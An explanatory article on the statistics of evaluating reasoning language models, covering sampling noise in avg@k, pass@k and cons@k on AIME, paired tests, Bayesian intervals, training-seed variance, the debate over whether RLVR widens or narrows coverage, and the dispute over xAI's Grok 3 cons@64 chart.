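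The number of samples needed depends on the precision required. Zhu and colleagues estimate that, for their four models, it takes between 69 and 116 runs to get an AIME average within one point of its true value with 90% confidence. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) drew 512 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and used them to simulate smaller evaluations. Avg@16 varied by several points across these simulations, so the paper reports avg@128 and recommends at least 64 samples when 128 takes too much compute.

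The samples also have to be independent. Software draws them with a random-number generator, whose starting point is called a seed. When Zhu and colleagues reused one seed for all 16 samples of each problem, the scores of their two smaller models never changed after the second sample, so their avg@16 was effectively avg@2 at best. Across 16 different seeds, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 ranged from 41.7% to 65.0%.

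The usual "plus or minus two standard errors" relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many observations follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that with fewer than a few hundred questions, the resulting error bars are usually much too small. In the extreme case, a model answers all 30 problems correctly in one run, and the standard error formula, with the observed rate put in for p, gives 100% plus or minus zero.

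### Which reinforcement-learning gains survived a second test

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The 15-point figure is probably a range, since independent samples on 30 fixed problems cannot have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. They then re-evaluated published models with the same software and hardware and the best sampling settings for each model, running AIME ten times and MATH-500 three times.

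The table shows each trained model's gain, in points, over the model it started from. The standard errors are calculated from the published standard deviations and cover only sampling error.

| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | R1-Distill-1.5B | +0.2 ± 2.4 | −1.0 ± 2.1 | +0.2 |
| Open-RS3 | R1-Distill-1.5B | +1.0 ± 2.1 | +2.4 ± 2.6 | −0.7 |
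| STILL-3 | R1-Distill-1.5B | +6.0 ± 2.3 | +1.7 ± 2.6 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill-1.5B | +7.6 ± 2.0 | +4.7 ± 2.0 | +3.0 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | +8.3 ± 2.6 | +8.0 ± 2.1 | +2.9 |
| Light-R1 | R1-Distill-7B | +0.7 ± 2.5 | +2.0 ± 2.2 | −0.6 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +2.0 ± 2.0 | +2.0 ± 1.6 | +12.6 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 ± 1.6 | −0.9 ± 1.6 | +12.2 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.3 ± 1.6 | +0.1 ± 1.5 | +15.1 |

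The gains of 10 to 15 points reported for Open-RS on several benchmarks disappeared. Among the models trained from DeepSeek's distilled ones, Hochlehnert and colleagues found robust gains across benchmarks only for DeepScaleR. They found no significant improvement for Open-RS, STILL-3 or Light-R1, and thought that FastCuRL's gain did not carry over convincingly to AIME 2025.

Some of these verdicts look a little harsh. One figure compares the trained models' averages with the spread of single runs of the starting model, but an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. By the standard errors above, STILL-3's gain on AIME 2024 is 2.6 standard errors, which would be unusual by chance, although its gain on AIME 2025 is well within the noise. FastCuRL's gains on the two tests are 3.7 and 2.3 standard errors.

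Reinforcement learning that started from Qwen's base models did much better. All three models in the table gained at least 12 points on MATH-500, which has enough problems that chance is unlikely to explain such a gain. LIMR and Oat-Zero also gained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, but not on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this difference to overfitting, meaning that the training recipes had become tuned to the older exam. Selection error may also contribute.

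Drawing more samples does not remove other differences between evaluations. One Open-RS model's AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points between computing clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. Zhu and colleagues found that scores differed by up to 3.9 points between versions of the AIME problems that handled the diagrams differently. These differences make it hard to compare a trained model's score with a base model's score copied from another paper.

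### What few samples do to pass@k and cons@k

With few samples, avg@k is noisy but still correct on average. Pass@k and cons@k have further problems.

When the number of samples n equals k, each problem counts as either 0 or 1 in pass@k. A problem with a success rate of 1/64 has a true pass@64 of about 64%, so with 64 samples it counts as solved about 64% of the time and as unsolved otherwise. If ten of the 30 AIME problems are like this, they alone give the benchmark's pass@64 a standard error of 5.1 points. The measured difference between two identical models then has a standard error of 7.2 points, or about two problems. Drawing 256 samples and using the unbiased estimator would reduce the 5.1 points to 2.1.

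The shortcut 1 − (1−c/n)^k adds to the error because it underestimates pass@k on average. For the same problem, its average estimate is 47% with 64 samples and 59% with 256, while the true value is 64%.

It is still common to estimate pass@k from only k samples per problem (n = k). *Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports pass@128 from 128 samples per problem. Its method gets the best or joint-best score on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 in every setting, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues take as evidence of broader coverage. The consistency is encouraging, but a lead of one problem on any single exam would mean little, because a model with a success rate of 1/128 on a problem misses it in more than a third of such evaluations. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) computes the average, pass@16 and majority score on AIME from the same 16 samples per problem. Only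 the average benefits fully from all 16 samples, because the other two scores reduce them to a yes or no for each problem.

The gap between cons@8 and cons@64 can be large. If a model answers a problem correctly 55% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the majority vote is right 55% of the time with one sample, 61% with seven or eight, and 79% with 63 or 64 (with ties broken at random). If training raises the success rate on such a problem from 45% to 55%, the expected gain is 22 points on cons@8 but 58 points on cons@64. A cons@8 score from one paper therefore can't substitute for a cons@64 score from another, even if both scores are free of measurement error.

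The remedy for both metrics is to draw many more samples than k. For voting, *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) proves that averaging the vote's result over all groups of k samples from the n drawn gives an unbiased estimate of cons@k. This estimate never has higher variance than a single vote among k samples, and it can be calculated without listing every group. Ousherovitch and Tewari approximate the average by storing 128 answers per problem and holding 500 votes, each among k answers drawn at random. This works well when k is much smaller than 128. At k = 128, all 500 votes use the same answers, so averaging them does not help.

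### What more problems cannot reveal

Liu proves that even a large benchmark can't make up for having few samples per problem. In the two-answer setting, J samples on each problem determine the voting accuracy for up to J votes. With more than J votes, two populations of problems can have different voting accuracies but give exactly the same results on J samples, however many problems the researcher tests.

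Two independent samples per problem can't distinguish a population where half the problems have a success rate of 0.3 and half have 0.7 from one where 80% have a success rate of 0.4 and 20% have 0.9. In both populations, on average, both samples are correct on 29% of problems, one is correct on 42%, and neither is correct on 29%.

| Result | Half at 0.3, half at 0.7 | 80% at 0.4, 20% at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
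| Both samples correct | 29% | 29% |
| One of two correct | 42% | 42% |
| Neither correct | 29% | 29% |
| Accuracy of a three-way vote | 50.0% | 47.6% |
| Accuracy of a very long vote | 50% | 20% |

Two samples per problem could not distinguish these populations, even with a million problems, although the accuracy of majority votes over many samples differs by 30 points. The first three rows depend only on the averages of p and p², which are the same for both populations. A three-sample vote also depends on the average of p³, and votes over more samples depend on the averages of higher powers.

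Pass@k has the same limit, since (1−p)^k contains powers of p up to k. Eight samples per problem therefore allow an unbiased estimate of pass@8 but not of pass@64. Estimating pass@k beyond the number of samples requires an assumption about how success rates vary between problems. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that an earlier method, which fits a particular family of curves to the observed rates, gives estimates of the distribution that are consistently too low.

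### Comparing two models problem by problem

Selection error looks discouraging at 6 points, but much of it cancels when two models attempt the same problems. An unusually hard exam lowers both scores. The researcher can therefore subtract one model's success rate from the other's on each problem, and use the spread of these differences:

SE of the difference = (standard deviation of the N differences) / √N.

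Suppose one model averages 60% and the other 66% on the same 30 problems, and each model's success rates vary between problems as much as those of the 32-billion-parameter model above. If the researcher ignores the pairing, the 6-point difference has a standard error of 8.8 points, so it is almost no evidence of a real gain. If the problem-by-problem differences have a standard deviation of 12 points, the paired standard error is 2.2 points, and the same gain is 2.7 standard errors. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* finds that pairing can let researchers detect differences several times smaller. With the same spread, detecting a 2-point gain four times in five would still take about 280 problems, or more than nine years of AIME papers.

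*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing these paired differences and their standard errors alongside the scores. To reduce the variance, it recommends drawing more answers per question but advises against lowering the temperature, since that would change the success rates.

Pairing helps less when each problem has only a yes or no, as with pass@k and cons@k at n = k. Problems that both models solve or both miss don't help separate them, so the test uses only the rest and computes how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as lopsided. *FIPO*'s newer algorithm was ahead by four problems on cons@32. Even if it won four and lost none, a split that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. The smallest split that reaches the conventional 5% level is six to none, a gap of 20 points on AIME. This is a strong reason to average votes over groups of samples, since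 the fractional scores show how close each problem was.

A bootstrap over problems is more flexible because it also works for quantities with no simple formula. The researcher draws 30 problems from the 30 with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and recomputes the difference between the models on that set. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) uses 10,000 resamples of 120 AIME problems, or four years of papers, to estimate the ratio of two gains in accuracy, and gets 90.5% with a fairly wide interval, from 77.0% to 108.6%.

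Comparing many models raises the risk of chance findings. Six models form 15 pairs, so testing every pair at the 5% level would produce 0.75 false differences on average if all six were equally good. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, tested six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that rankings need both pairing by question and a correction for the number of comparisons. The same applies when a researcher evaluates ten checkpoints from one training run and reports the best.

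### Bayesian intervals

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose replacing pass@k and plain averages with a Bayesian estimate. They start by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely on each problem. After c correct answers in n samples, the expected success rate is

m = (c+1) / (n+2),

and the score is the mean of m over the N problems. Its uncertainty is

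σ = √(Σ m(1−m) / (n+3)) / N,

which is nearly the same as the standard error of avg@n when n is large. Unlike the ordinary formula, it never falls to zero when every sample is correct. The estimate also ranks models in exactly the same order as avg@n, because it rescales every model's average in the same way.

Ranking two models with close scores correctly can take many samples. In simulations of two artificial models with true averages of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 problems, 80 samples per problem gave the right order 83.7% of the time, and reaching about 95% took 199 samples per problem. In a test of 20 real models on AIME 2025, 80 samples per problem separated them into only 11 ranks.

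When n is small, the method pulls estimates too strongly toward 50%. For the model that solves all 30 problems in one run, each problem has m = 2/3, so the estimated score is 66.7%, with an uncertainty of 4.3 points. This happens because treating each problem's success rate as completely unknown amounts, over 30 independent problems, to a strong belief that the average is near 50%. If the uniform starting assumption applies to one overall accuracy instead, the same data give an estimate of 96.9% and a 95% interval from 88.8% to 99.9%. With 64 samples per problem, the method only lowers an observed average of 70% to 69.4%.

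Hariri and colleagues also argue that pass@k produces unstable rankings. On problems from HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, the Bayesian ranking of 11 models took an average of 44 samples per problem to settle, while the best pass@k ranking took about 70. But they define the correct ranking by the average over all 80 samples, so the comparison shows that pass@k is an inefficient way to estimate the order of the averages. Supporters of pass@k at large k want it for other purposes. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), a follow-up, presents the pass@k measures and the Bayesian estimate as alternative ways to rank models.

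The rule of thumb of declaring no winner while the two 95% intervals overlap guards against false wins but can miss real differences. When two equally wide intervals just touch, the scores are 2.8 standard errors of the difference apart, though 2 would normally be enough. The intervals also cover only the error from sampling the model's answers, so they apply to these problems and not to next year's exam.

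### Why a spread over three seeds is not a confidence interval

Training is random as well as evaluation, so the same method run with a different seed produces a different model. Researchers who want to show that a method works, and not just that one model turned out well, train several times and report the mean and standard deviation, usually over three runs.

That standard deviation describes the spread of the runs. A 95% confidence interval for the mean of three runs extends about 2.5 standard deviations on each side, because three values estimate the true spread poorly. The true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the observed one.

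*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports 8.89 ± 1.92 for ordinary GRPO on AIME 2024 and 15.56 ± 1.92 for its own method, each over three training runs of a 3-billion-parameter model. These scores correspond to three, three and two problems solved with GRPO, and five, five and four with the new method. Each standard deviation comes from one run solving one fewer problem than the other two. On AIME 2025, the gain is 2.2 points with a standard error of 2.2. Larger gains can be convincing even with three runs. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) reports a gain of 6.4 points on AIME 2024 with standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.4, and a gain of that size is too large to attribute to the choice of seeds. But all the runs used the same 30 problems, so agreement between seeds does not measure selection error.

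A consistent set of three-seed results can look stronger than it is. *Residual Advantage* (Chen and Pang, October 2026) adds guidance from a larger model to two reinforcement-learning algorithms and tests two model sizes on three benchmarks with avg@8 and pass@8. The method improves all 24 of the three-seed means. If each mean were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all 24 would rise by chance about one time in 17 million. However, the six scores for each combination of model and algorithm come from the same training runs, and the avg@8 and pass@8 scores come from the same samples. If each group of six always rose or fell together, there would be only four independent outcomes, and all 24 means would rise by chance one time in 16.

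The gains on MATH-500 are good evidence that the method helps, but the individual AIME results are weaker evidence. For the smaller model trained with GRPO, pass@8 on AIME 2024 rose from 20.0% to 24.4%, an increase from 18 to 22 successes out of 90 over three runs of 30 problems each.

Averaging each run over all its problems before comparing methods hides the variation between problems. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026), which has three seeds and 40 tasks per benchmark, therefore averages over the seeds and compares the methods task by task. According to the paper, pairing by seed would give misleadingly narrow intervals. All six of its intervals include zero.

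The number of runs needed rises quickly as the gain gets smaller. If the standard deviation between runs is σ and the true gain is Δ, detecting the gain 80% of the time takes about 16σ²/Δ² runs of each method. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, measured a standard deviation of about 5 points. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain about 99. Part of the variation may be sampling error, which a team can reduce by drawing more samples from each finished model. Averaging out the rest requires more training runs, which few teams can afford. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* used a single training seed for each method because of the cost. One ordinary GRPO run in that paper took 120 to 144 hours, so 16 would take at least 1,920 hours.

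## Does it show lost ability when the base model overtakes at large k?

Critics of comparing models by pass@k at large k mostly accept that base models often overtake trained ones, but dispute that this shows lost ability. They argue that some of the correct answers may be luck, that the prompt or temperature may suit one model better, and that a different training recipe might have kept the base model from overtaking.

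### Lucky answers

Uniform guessing finds an AIME answer within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time, so on average it would solve about 19 of 30 problems. Yue and colleagues' trained 7-billion-parameter model also solved 19 problems on AIME 2024, and its base model solved 23. The match is a coincidence, since models don't guess uniformly, but it shows that one correct answer in 1,024 samples is weak evidence that a model can solve a problem.

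Guessing usually helps the base model more than the trained one, because training tends to make a model's answers less varied, which leaves fewer chances to hit the right one by accident. Suppose neither model can work out the answer to a problem. The base model's samples spread evenly over 200 plausible numbers, one of which is correct, while the trained model always gives one of five wrong numbers. The base model's pass@1024 on this problem is 99.4% and the trained model's is zero.

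Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore propose a stricter score, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It counts a sample only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning before the answer, are correct. If D of n samples pass both tests, the estimate for a problem is the usual pass@k formula with D in place of c.

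Wen and colleagues had far too many solutions to read by hand, so they used another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as the judge. They prompted it to look for calculation errors, faulty logic, misused concepts and missing steps, even when the final answer is right, and to finish with a yes or a no. They ran the judge three times on each solution and report the score under three rules, which accept a solution if any, most or all of the verdicts are positive.

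They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR on about 17,000 math problems with whole-number answers. The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@K and sometimes overtook it, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training data cutoff.

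On two of the other three benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, the trained model's advantage was much less clear, because the base model could already solve most of the problems properly within a few tries. On the third, Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch with the training data, since Minerva has many physics problems and free-form answers.

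In their examples, the base model reaches correct answers through faulty reasoning. One AIME 2024 problem concerns rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model assumed the rhombus was a square, put its centre in the wrong place and still arrived at the correct answer, 480. On a problem about a tetrahedron, it used a wrong volume formula, skipped the final calculation and gave the correct answer, 104. It may have memorised the second answer rather than reached it by luck, because the exam was public before the model's release.

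The judge also makes mistakes, and wrongly accepted solutions matter more as K grows. Suppose a model produces 20 flawed solutions that reach the right answer to one problem, and the judge has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting each. The chance that it accepts at least one is 88%. Requiring three positive verdicts for each solution cuts this to 2% if the verdicts are independent, but a judge that wrongly accepts a solution once may well do so again. Wrong rejections lower the base model's score more, since it may have only one or two valid solutions to a hard problem where the trained model has hundreds. Wen and colleagues checked difficult cases by hand, and the trained model scored well even under the strictest rule. The direction of the AIME result is therefore probably right for this pair of models, but the size of the gap is less certain.

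They also explain why training on final answers could improve the reasoning. Let q be the chance that a sample's reasoning is valid, α the chance that valid reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that invalid reasoning does. The average reward is qα + (1−q)β. With σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the expected GRPO advantages in a large group are

valid reasoning: (1−q)(α−β)/σ

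invalid reasoning: −q(α−β)/σ.

As long as α is greater than β, the update favours valid reasoning on average. For example, with q = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the average reward is 0.26, so validly reasoned samples score 0.64 above it and the others 0.16 below it.

This result is compatible with sharpening, though. If q is zero, the model never samples valid reasoning, so training has none to reinforce. A flawed solution that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a valid one. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Wen and colleagues examined training problems that the model answered correctly almost every time after 400 training steps. On the median problem, the judge still marked about 30% of the solutions with correct answers as flawed.

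### What reading the solutions by hand showed

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about luck. For the problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its samples, where luck is most likely, they read every solution with a correct answer and counted how many problems had at least one valid solution.

| Benchmark | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
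| AIME 2024, after filtering | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Math problems with pictures | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

For AIME 2024, the researchers first removed the problems that looked easy to guess. They asked the 7-billion-parameter base model to answer without any reasoning and dropped the problems it occasionally got right. The pass@k curves on the remaining 18 of the 30 problems looked much like the originals. Seven of the 18 were problems the base model had solved only rarely, but the researchers left one out of the count because its solution skipped steps and they could not decide whether it was valid.

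The GSM8K result is good evidence that most of the base model's rare successes there were real, but these are grade-school problems. The AIME counts are too small to support firm conclusions. The exact 95% confidence interval is 36% to over 99% for five out of six, and 22% to 96% for four out of six. The filter also can't catch a model that writes a page of plausible but wrong working and then happens to give the right number.

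The two groups also applied different standards. Wen and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if their judge found no errors in it, while a human reader might forgive a slip that does not affect the argument. They also used a larger base model, so their results and the hand checks don't strictly contradict each other.

Lucky guesses cannot explain every case where the base model overtakes at large k. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes the tests, and He, Fried and Welleck found it on Lean proofs, where a program checks every step. In the first version of their paper, Wen and colleagues called pass@K a flawed measure of reasoning. In the conference version, they limited this criticism to math and treated pass@K as reliable for code.

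### Did both models get a fair prompt and temperature?

Yue and colleagues sampled both models at a temperature of 0.6. Training concentrates a model's probability on fewer next tokens, so the same temperature gives less varied output after training than before. A user who can make hundreds of attempts might reasonably raise the trained model's temperature to compensate.

Yue and colleagues tested whether lower entropy explains the narrowing by matching the two models' entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about its next token on average. On AMC23, the trained model's entropy was 0.22 at a temperature of 0.6. Raising the temperature to 0.9 brought it to 0.47, about the same as the base model's at 0.6. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but still trailed the base model's at large k. They conclude that lower entropy explains part of the narrowing but not all of it.

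Matching the average entropy doesn't guarantee equally varied answers, because most tokens in a solution are routine and only a few determine which approach it takes. *Steepest Paths First* (Lin, Fang and Yan, 2026) describes a training run in which average token entropy barely fell while the model became fixed on particular wrong answers. Raising the temperature may therefore fail to restore the lost variety. This is a weakness of the test, but not much of a defense of the trained model, because variety that users can't recover by changing the temperature is lost in practice.

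The prompt can matter even more. Lin, Fang and Yan used Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that can reason at length before answering. A standard template turns this off by inserting an empty block where the reasoning would go. They trained the model for 100 steps with reasoning off, then tested it with reasoning off and on. They also trained a second copy with reasoning on.

The middle columns of the table cover 250 of the harder problems in MATH. The last two cover 50 problems that the base model had missed in 64 samples with reasoning off. Each of these problems was scored on 192 new samples, with another language model judging the reasoning.

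| Model | Reasoning in the test | pass@1 | pass@256 | Hard problems: any correct answer | Hard problems: any valid solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Off | 25.8% | 89.6% | 48% | 16% |
| Trained with reasoning off | Off | 62.9% | 92.8% | 64% | 52% |
| Base | On | 61.4% | 92.8% | 60% | 50% |
| Trained with reasoning off | On | 68.6% | 93.2% | 66% | 60% |
| Trained with reasoning on | On | 63.9% | 92.4% | 64% | 52% |

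The first two rows look like Wen and colleagues' result. With reasoning off, the base model often reached the right answer to a hard problem without a valid argument, and training raised the share of hard problems with a valid solution from 16% to 52%. But changing the template without any training raised it to 50% (third row), so most of the apparent gain in coverage came from an ability the base model already had but did not show with the original prompt.

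With reasoning on, both trained models scored within 0.4 points of the base model on pass@256, so neither clearly gained or lost coverage. However, they didn't solve exactly the same problems as the base model. The model trained with reasoning on found valid solutions to six hard problems that the base model missed, and missed five that the base model solved. The other trained model gained six and lost one, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight if it and the base model were equally good.

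These figures come from a single run of a very small model that had already learned to reason at length. Qwen2.5-32B has no reasoning mode to turn on, so a better prompt might not close the gap Wen and colleagues measured. The judge may also be biased toward longer solutions. On easier problems, it accepted 81% of the base model's correct answers with reasoning off and 96% with it on, although some of that difference surely reflects better solutions.

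### Recipes that report wider coverage

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current RLVR, and small changes to their own training recipe affected their results. Drawing 32 samples per training problem instead of eight improved the trained model's pass@128, although the base model still overtook it. They had the resources for only 220 steps of that run, so it does not show what longer training would do.

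ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project, trained for much longer and on several kinds of task. Its researchers suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one domain and stopped before real exploration could begin. They reported lasting pass@k gains and new reasoning patterns, although Wen and colleagues note that the ProRL researchers also acknowledged some pass@k losses. The evidence is weaker on competition math, since ProRL's model, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, is one of the two that did poorly on MATH-Beyond.

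The clearest results without a teacher are in programming. In the conference version, Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with the distilled model it started from on six versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems. The trained model's pass@K was clearly higher on most versions, with K up to 1,024. A second trained model, Skywork-OR1, also stayed ahead of its starting model on the latest version, though at large K the two differed only on medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues had found the usual crossing for a different programming model, DeepCoder-14B, so the result seems to depend on the model and training recipe.

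A lead at K = 1,024 may still close with more sampling, as AceReason-Nemotron's apparent gain on four AIME problems did.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report larger gains with some help from a teacher. GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every sample fails, so they first draw up to 256 samples per problem and record how many attempts the model needs before its first success. They then choose ten problems that take the model between 33 and 256 attempts and ten that it still fails after 256. The model trains briefly on a teacher's worked solutions to these 20 problems, and then GRPO continues on a wider set. The cycle runs three times, with new measurements each time.

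Across five models and three benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500), average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models. With ordinary RLVR, it ended 0.5 points below them. These results show that a model can gain coverage while its single-attempt accuracy also improves.

This method is not purely RLVR, because RLVR trains a model on its own samples and this method also uses a teacher's solutions. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation can widen coverage, so they could accept this result and keep their view of RLVR. But 60 worked solutions are very few compared with ordinary distillation, and reinforcement learning may spread their benefit to other problems. Measuring its contribution would require comparing the full method with a model that gets the same 60 solutions but no reinforcement learning.

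*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) uses no teacher and changes only the parameter updates. On some updates, the algorithm takes a small trial step in the direction that lowers the reward fastest. It computes the gradient there, then returns to the original parameters and applies that gradient. This favours regions where small parameter changes reduce the reward only slightly.

Kim and colleagues define sharpening as growth in the probability ratio between a common correct solution and a rarer correct one. They prove that this ratio grows less under their update than under ordinary GRPO, provided that the correction outweighs their approximation errors over the whole run. In their experiments, adding the change to GRPO and two of its variants consistently raised pass@256 without lowering single-attempt accuracy. An improvement over GRPO may mean only that the model lost less of its base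 model's coverage, not that it gained any.

### The answer can change during training

A researcher who tests only the final model may also miss an earlier gain. For example, Yue and colleagues' GRPO run had a small lead on MATH500 at step 150 and later lost it.

Lin, Fang and Yan found a larger reversal in a control experiment. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on the base model's most common answer to each problem instead of the correct one. That answer was correct for 62.7% of the problems that had a usable majority. The table shows the changes from the base model on 512 test problems, in percentage points.

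| Reward and training step | Single-sample accuracy | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's majority answer, step 40 | +20.0 | +4.3 |
| Base model's majority answer, step 100 | +16.9 | −4.9 |
| Correct answer, step 100 | +32.5 | +7.4 |

At step 40, the run trained on majority answers seemed to have widened coverage. By step 100 it had lost coverage, even though a single sample was still far more accurate than the base model's. The loss is too large to attribute to chance (paired test, p = 0.0002).

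The run trained on correct answers did not reverse in this way. Its pass@64 was above the base model's at all seven checkpoints, and most of the gain came by step 20. Single-sample accuracy rose almost ten more points after that. All of these tests had reasoning turned off, so part of the gain in coverage is again ability that the template had hidden. The reversal therefore shows that wrong rewards can destroy coverage late in training, but it is not evidence that ordinary RLVR does.

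### Can sharpening create a new ability?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that training can produce a new ability even if it only makes existing skills more reliable. A long solution needs every step to be right. If the steps succeed independently, the chance of solving the whole problem is the product of their success rates.

In their example, a problem has five steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time, so it solves the problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If training raises each step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.7⁵, or 16.8%. They treat a problem as beyond a model when its success rate is below about 2.3%, and as within its ability when the rate is at least 12.5%. The lower threshold comes from a standard rule of thumb that if none of 128 samples succeeds, the true rate is probably below 3/128. The upper threshold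 corresponds to one expected success in eight samples.

By these definitions, the five-step problem goes from impossible to solvable. Wang, Li and colleagues describe the base model as having no successes in 128 samples, but a model with a success rate of 0.24% would have about a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 samples and about a 92% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues would therefore probably say the base model could already solve the problem.

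Longer problems make the disagreement harder to settle by definition. With ten steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from 0.0006% to 2.8%. The base model has a 0.6% chance of solving the problem in 1,024 samples, while the trained model has a 97% chance in 128. Improving the individual steps would be enough to make the trained model's pass@k far higher at any practical k.

To test the idea, Wang, Li and colleagues invented four systems of symbolic algebra that the models could not have seen. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO only on single operations, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. After training, the models solved some problems they could not solve before. The product of the success rates on individual steps predicted success on whole problems fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

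Training also made some individual skills worse, because GRPO maximizes the average reward and may weaken one skill while improving others. If four of the five steps improve from 30% to 70% but the fifth falls from 30% to 0.3%, multiplying the probabilities shows that the chance of solving the problem drops from 0.24% to 0.07%. The same mechanism can therefore explain why coverage rises on some problems and falls on others. The experiment shows that RLVR can create new abilities this way, but not how often it does so on a benchmark such as AIME, because real math problems rarely divide into fixed, independent steps.

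### What would settle it

To convince Yue and colleagues, a trained model would have to solve problems that its base model misses even with very heavy sampling, without having learned from a teacher model. For example, no successes in 100,000 samples would put the base model's success rate on a problem below about 0.003%. If the trained model solved the same problems 5% of the time, it would be hard to call the change sharpening.

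Wen and colleagues would want the reverse comparison to count only valid reasoning, on difficult problems published after the base model's training cutoff. If the base model solved more of those problems with sound arguments, their main objection would fail. Lean proofs suit this test because checking them requires no fallible judge. Given Lin, Fang and Yan's results, each model should also get the prompt that suits it best.

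A convincing case of lost ability would be a problem that the base model solves properly 5% of the time and the trained model never solves in 1,024 samples. The trained model's success rate would then be below about 0.3%, at least 17 times lower than the base model's. A problem that the base model solves once in 1,024 samples and the trained model never solves is much weaker evidence, because two equally good models would often differ this way.

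## How to read the three numbers when comparing two models

In February 2025 the company xAI announced its Grok 3 models with a chart of AIME 2025 scores. Two Grok 3 models came out ahead of o3-mini-high, which was then OpenAI's best available model. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) gives the larger model's score as 93.3% and labels it cons@64. OpenAI employees quickly pointed out that the chart had no cons@64 score for o3-mini-high, according to TechCrunch's report, reposted by Kowatek. Data Phoenix, a technology news site, gave these figures:

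| Model | Single attempt | cons@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | Not on the chart |

On single attempts, o3-mini-high was ahead of both. With an average of 86.6%, it could have scored anywhere from 73% to 100% on cons@64, because cons@k is at least 2·avg@k − 1. The chart therefore could not show which company's model was better with voting.

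Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had only followed OpenAI's example. OpenAI had also mixed the two metrics in a chart, but Data Phoenix notes that it did so to make a different point. OpenAI showed that o3-mini-high with one attempt beat the older o1 even when o1 used a majority vote over 64 attempts. That comparison put the model OpenAI was promoting at a disadvantage, whereas xAI's chart favoured Grok 3.

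In xAI's defence, it had also published the single-attempt scores, and its claim to be competitive was reasonable. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, a news item from deeplearning.ai, reports that Grok 3 mini beat o3-mini-high on AIME 2024 in its usual mode. The testing company Vals AI later ran both companies' small models eight times on each of the 2024 and 2025 exams. Its *AIME* page lists o3 Mini at 86.5% and Grok 3 Mini Reasoning at 85.0%, a difference of less than one problem in 60.

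The label "cons@64" doesn't fully specify how a score was calculated. A single vote on each of 30 problems normally gives a whole number of correct answers, but 90.8% is 27.25 problems. The score could be an average of four separate votes, or it could include a quarter of a point for a four-way tie. The announcement does not give the scoring rule.

### What has to match

A reader who wants to compare two scores should check these conditions first:

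- The definition of the metric, including how a vote handles ties and missing answers.
- The number of attempts k, and the number of samples n behind the estimate.
- The temperature, and any other setting that limits which tokens the model can draw.
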